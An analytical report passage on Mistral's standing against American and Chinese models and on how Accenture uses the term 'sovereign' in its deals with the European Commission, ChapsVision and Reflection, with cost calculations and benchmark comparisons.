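"Today, we do not yet own the best language models," Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, wrote in June, though he insisted that the gap with the American models had been shrinking. Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute Tübingen said that Mistral had "fallen far behind" over the past two years and blamed Europe's shortage of large data centres and electricity, which Mistral cannot fix quickly. Both commented before Mistral released Large 4, so neither judgement applies directly to its current best model.

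Mistral did badly on at least one specialised test. The Next Web reported that Estonian researchers measured how well 60 models filtered out Russian disinformation, and Mistral's top model at the time came around 47th. Open-weight models were the weakest group overall. Mistral's result should concern the French government, which has promised every civil servant an assistant based on the company's technology. It is much less relevant to a bank whose assistant answers only from loan files.

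Chinese open-weight models are a more direct threat to Mistral than American ones. In January 2025 China's DeepSeek released a model that came close to matching the leading American systems. A bank that runs a Chinese model on its own servers is as protected from a cut-off as it would be with Mistral, since nobody can recall either copy. If the Chinese model does better on the bank's own files, Mistral has to win on its support, its European legal base or the bank's reluctance to use Chinese technology. These can be good reasons to choose Mistral, but they have little to do with the four tests.

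The gap matters most in work where a small difference in ability decides whether the model succeeds at all. One example is finding unknown flaws in software, which Mythos 5 is considered especially good at. A security team with a weaker model may miss a flaw that an attacker with a better one finds. The gap also matters in long programming tasks, where an early mistake can spoil everything that follows. A model well below the best may be good enough for sorting shipping documents, translating or drafting routine messages. The French AI and Digital Council added that the most advanced models do not necessarily bring large productivity gains yet.

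A client can compare the cost of a weaker model with the cost of an interruption. Suppose a bank handles 10,000 loan applications a year, with an average of two missing documents in each. In its tests, an American model finds 97% of the missing documents and a Mistral model finds 94%. The Mistral model would miss this many more each year:

10,000 × 2 × (0.97 − 0.94) = 600 documents

If each takes ten minutes to sort out later, the weaker model costs the bank 100 hours a year. Now suppose that the assistant saves an hour per application and the bank loses it for 19 days, about as long as Fable 5 was unavailable:

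10,000 × 19 ÷ 365 ≈ 520 hours

On these invented figures, Mistral would be the better choice only if such an interruption happened more than about once every five years. If the bank could switch to an older American model within two days, as Anthropic's customers probably could in June, it would lose only about 55 hours each time. Interruptions would then have to happen nearly twice a year to justify choosing the weaker model.

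A bank that doesn't fear losing every American model for good, and isn't legally required to keep its files on its own machines, could use an American model every day and keep a tested Mistral model in reserve. It would have to pay for servers that are idle most of the time, or rent them when needed and accept a slower start. It would also have to repeat its tests whenever the loan process changed, because the reserve might otherwise fail when needed.

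## Accenture's other sovereign AI projects in Europe and the United States

Accenture can sell sovereign AI solutions without Mistral. In a survey published in November 2025, it found that 62% of European organisations, and 76% of those in banking, were seeking sovereign solutions because of geopolitical uncertainty. Accenture benefits from high figures because it sells such solutions, and organisations that seek them may not buy any.

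In the second half of 2026, Accenture announced an assistant for the European Commission, an agreement with the French data company ChapsVision and a partnership with the American AI developer Reflection. It does not appear to have named Mistral in connection with any of them.

### The European Commission's assistant

Accenture began work in September 2025 on an AI assistant for the European Commission's Directorate-General for International Partnerships, which manages much of the EU's development cooperation. The assistant went live in March 2026. It combines language models with the department's internal documents and internet access, and Accenture adapted it to the department's terminology and procedures.

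By mid-July, the assistant had received over 400,000 queries from more than 2,000 regular users, according to Accenture (2026). That is about 200 queries per user, or two to three per working day.

Accenture did not explain what counts as a regular user or how many employees have access. It said the assistant helps staff move faster on complex policy and funding decisions, but gave no figures for time saved or errors. The number of queries is a poor measure of either, because an employee who rephrases a question twice after a bad answer adds three queries to the total. Accenture said its future plans include a system for rating answers and agents that will carry out defined tasks. The department would do well to collect the ratings first, since a mistake by an agent can do more damage than a wrong answer an employee has a chance to notice.

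Accenture has not disclosed which models the assistant uses, who developed them or which cloud they run on, referring only to "advanced language models". The Commission's other tools use both European and American technology, so they do not indicate whose models the assistant uses. The Commission's translation department built a model on Mixtral 8x7B, an older open-weight model from Mistral, partly because the Commission wanted European technology, Slator reported. But the Commission's GPT@EC tool has used OpenAI's GPT-4o on Microsoft's cloud, according to the European Ombudsman, whose staff also use the tool.

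Work on the assistant began five months before Accenture and Mistral signed their agreement, so Accenture and the department had probably chosen the models by then. If the assistant contains no Mistral model, that would therefore be weak evidence of how Accenture treats Mistral. The planned agents will be a better test, because Accenture can now offer Mistral's products for them.

Accenture did not call the assistant sovereign, which is surprising because the Commission had called for more technological sovereignty only a month earlier. The assistant may rely on an American model, or the department may prefer not to reveal its suppliers for security reasons. A member of the European Parliament could ask the Commission which explanation is correct.

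### The agreement with ChapsVision

ChapsVision has nearly 1,100 employees, about as many as Mistral, and revenue of about €200 million. Its main product, Argonos, collects and cleans data in many formats, such as emails, call recordings and satellite images. It then arranges the data in a knowledge graph, a network of linked people, places and events. An investigator can use the graph to find a connection between two suspects who have never spoken, such as an address both have used.

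In June 2026, France picked Argonos to replace Gotham, a similar product from the American company Palantir. France's domestic intelligence service has used Gotham since late 2016, when it chose the product for lack of a French alternative. Journal du Net's *ChapsVision* (2026) described Argonos as a mature product that the service would receive within months, but Baba Aissa's *Validée sur le papier, pas encore sur le terrain* (2026) cautioned that Argonos was still unproven in the field and that the switch would take years.

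Accenture and ChapsVision announced an agreement on 1 December 2026. ChapsVision supplies its Argonos software, and Accenture adapts it to each industry and installs it. The companies will start with the public sector, aerospace, defence, banking and operators of critical infrastructure. Clients will be able to run Argonos on their own premises or in what the companies call sovereign clouds, according to ABC Bourse's *Accenture et ChapsVision s’allient pour des solutions souveraines de données et d’IA* (2026). The companies also plan joint sales and new products for particular industries.

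The ChapsVision plan resembles the Mistral agreement, but its training programmes will certify Accenture's own employees, whereas Accenture and Mistral promised to teach clients' staff to run the technology. Certification should make projects easier to staff, but it won't make clients less dependent on Accenture.

Macchi, Accenture's head of Europe, also promised less in December than in February, when he said Mistral's technology offers "complete ownership". In December he said only that clients would keep greater control over their data, technology and hosting. The December wording describes both agreements more accurately.

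ABC Bourse mentioned neither Mistral nor any other developer of language models in its report on the agreement. Argonos offers AI assistants, and its search technology, which ChapsVision gained by buying Sinequa, includes retrieval, so some language model has to write the answers. A Mistral model would be an obvious choice, since Argonos organises a client's data and Mistral's models can interpret it. But the supplier remains undisclosed, so a defence ministry that wants no American technology would have to ask whose model Argonos uses.

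ChapsVision (2026) bases its claim to sovereignty largely on ownership, stressing that all its shareholders are European and that it designs and operates Argonos in Europe. Mistral would not meet that standard, because several of its large investors are American. A supplier that does meet it would stop doing so as soon as its shareholders sold to a foreign buyer. European ownership also doesn't show that a supplier is financially sound. Intelligence Online's *Plombé par la plateforme des interceptions judiciaires, ChapsVision mise sur Argonos* (2026) reports that trouble in ChapsVision's judicial wiretapping business weighed heavily on its 2025 accounts, although the company expects double-digit growth in the coming years. A client would need to know who would maintain Argonos if ChapsVision could not.

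Accenture also works with Palantir, so it can sell a European client either Palantir's software or the French product that is replacing it.

### The partnership with Reflection

One day after the ChapsVision announcement, Accenture Federal Services, a subsidiary with 15,000 employees that works for the US government, announced a partnership with Reflection. Two former Google DeepMind researchers founded Reflection in New York in March 2024. Nvidia is among its backers, and investors value it at $25 billion, according to *Reflection AI unveils its first open model, Beam* (Forlini, 2026). Reflection already had agreements to supply its models to the US Department of Energy and Department of War.

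More than 5,000 developers and engineers at Accenture Federal Services, about a third of its staff, will get access to Beam, Reflection's first open-weight model. They will report on how it performs in government work, and Reflection will give them early access to its future models. The two companies are also developing customised models for the US government. One national security customer will use Reflection's models to automate a task on air-gapped machines, which have no connection to outside networks. Accenture Federal Services did not name the customer or the task. Accenture and Mistral have not announced a comparable staff figure or joint project.

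Beam is a mixture of experts, like Mistral's Large 4, but about half the size. It has 501 billion parameters and uses 23 billion at a time. At 8 bits each, the parameters fill about 501 gigabytes, so seven 80-gigabyte processors could hold them, compared with 13 for Large 4. Turing Post reported that Reflection released Beam under the Apache 2.0 licence. A large European bank therefore has clearer rights to this American model than to Mistral's Medium 3.5, which would require a commercial contract.

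Beam scored 80.1 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests how well agents complete tasks on a command line, while Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, scored 88.3. Reflection reported both figures itself (Constantin, 2026, *Reflection’s first open-weight model, Beam, aims at China’s GLM-5.2*). It argues that Beam makes up for the lower score by using fewer tokens per task, which lowers the cost. Many American companies were already adopting Chinese models because they are cheap (Marshall, 2026, *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens*). For a security agency that will not use Chinese technology, the more relevant competitors are American, such as the larger open-weight model that Meta released a day before Beam.

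The partners describe their offer as "sovereign Super Intelligence", using the Trump administration's name for AI. Their argument is similar to the one Accenture and Mistral made in February. Reflection's chief executive, Misha Laskin, has argued that AI has to be open for anyone to own it.

Accenture Federal Services said agencies would have "total visibility" into the model's parameters, training data and outputs. An open-weight model can't guarantee this, because downloading it reveals its parameters but not the trillions of words it was trained on. Agencies would need separate access to the training data, and the partners did not explain how agencies would get it.

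Mistral has no announced role in this partnership. Its open-weight models can also run on air-gapped machines, so the control Accenture describes does not by itself explain why an agency would choose Beam. The most likely reason is nationality, since Mistral would be a foreign supplier for an American agency, just as OpenAI would be for a French ministry.

Accenture also sells federal agencies a service built on Google's Gemini models, which agencies cannot download. Accenture and Google had introduced the service six weeks earlier, and it places engineers inside agencies to build agents on Gemini, according to Morningstar's *Accenture, Google Team Up on Agentic AI Capabilities for Federal Agencies* (2026). Agencies can therefore get either Gemini or Beam through Accenture.

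### What Accenture means by "sovereign"

The table compares the three projects.

| Project | Language model | Mistral's role | Meaning of "sovereign" |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission assistant | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Accenture did not use the word |
| ChapsVision | Not disclosed | Not named | European ownership, with hosting on site or in a sovereign cloud |
| Reflection | Beam | None announced | An American open-weight model on an agency's own infrastructure |

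In June 2025, Accenture added "sovereign" features to AI Refinery, its platform for building AI systems with Nvidia's technology. It said these would help European organisations keep control of critical data (Accenture, 2025). In January 2026, Sweet, its chief executive, linked sovereign AI to countries' need for data centres (Bloomberg, *Accenture CEO Says Countries Need Data Centres for Sovereign AI*, 2026).

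Accenture makes its broadest case for sovereign AI on a web page that describes a growing need for "local ownership and control over all elements of the AI stack", from infrastructure to applications. The product it offers there was also built with Nvidia. European clients that buy it may control their data and applications, but they still depend on an American company for a central part of the system. TechMarketView's *Accenture and NVIDIA target European sovereign AI needs* (2025) described Europe's choice as between technological autonomy and "managed dependency", and the second term fits this product better.

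### Selling independence on both sides of the Atlantic

Within two days, Accenture offered Europeans a French alternative to American software and Americans a domestic model, and described both as sovereign. It could be accused of using the word only as a sales label, applied to whatever a client's government would like to hear. Accenture's own advice to executives gives this criticism some support, because it is broad enough for almost any product to count as sovereign. According to a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin (2025), Accenture urged executives to treat sovereignty as a source of value as well as a way to reduce risk, and recommended combining local trust with global technology.

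Accenture did not call the European Commission's assistant "sovereign", which is slight evidence against the charge that it uses the word purely for marketing. A company doing that would surely have applied the word to a project for the EU's own executive.

Accenture could also reply that independence is always relative to some other party. A French ministry may worry that the US government will cut off its software, while an American agency has no reason to fear foreign-policy pressure from its own government. Each can be independent in its own jurisdiction, and one company can honestly help both. Working with both kinds of client may even make Accenture better at the job, since installing a model on isolated machines takes much the same skill in Virginia as in Paris.

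The two clients do not get equal independence, although this reply is mostly right about the products. Reflection trained Beam on Nvidia's chips, and Mistral also relies on them. The chips are domestic technology for an American agency but one more foreign dependence for a French ministry. Accenture is also a foreign dependence for the ministry, whereas it serves American agencies through a US subsidiary. A ministry that picks ChapsVision for its European shareholders and then hires Accenture to run the software has brought in a company within reach of the CLOUD Act.

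American agencies' usual suppliers, such as OpenAI and Google, are already American, so Beam mainly makes the agencies less dependent on a single company's service. When Anthropic withdrew its two models in June, American customers lost them too, but an agency with its own copy of Beam could have carried on working. Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026) mentioned the withdrawal in connection with a surge of interest in open models.

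Because "sovereign" covers so much, clients need more precise criteria. In *European Defence AI*, Finabel, an organisation that promotes cooperation between European armies, judged defence projects by three: control over access, the ability to maintain and adapt the system, and credible alternatives. Beam does well on all three because an agency can keep its copy, has the right to modify it and could switch to another open-weight model. Argonos gives a client control over access if it runs on the client's own servers, but maintenance depends on ChapsVision or Accenture, and France spent years looking for an alternative to Palantir. Outsiders cannot apply the criteria to the Commission's assistant until its suppliers are disclosed.
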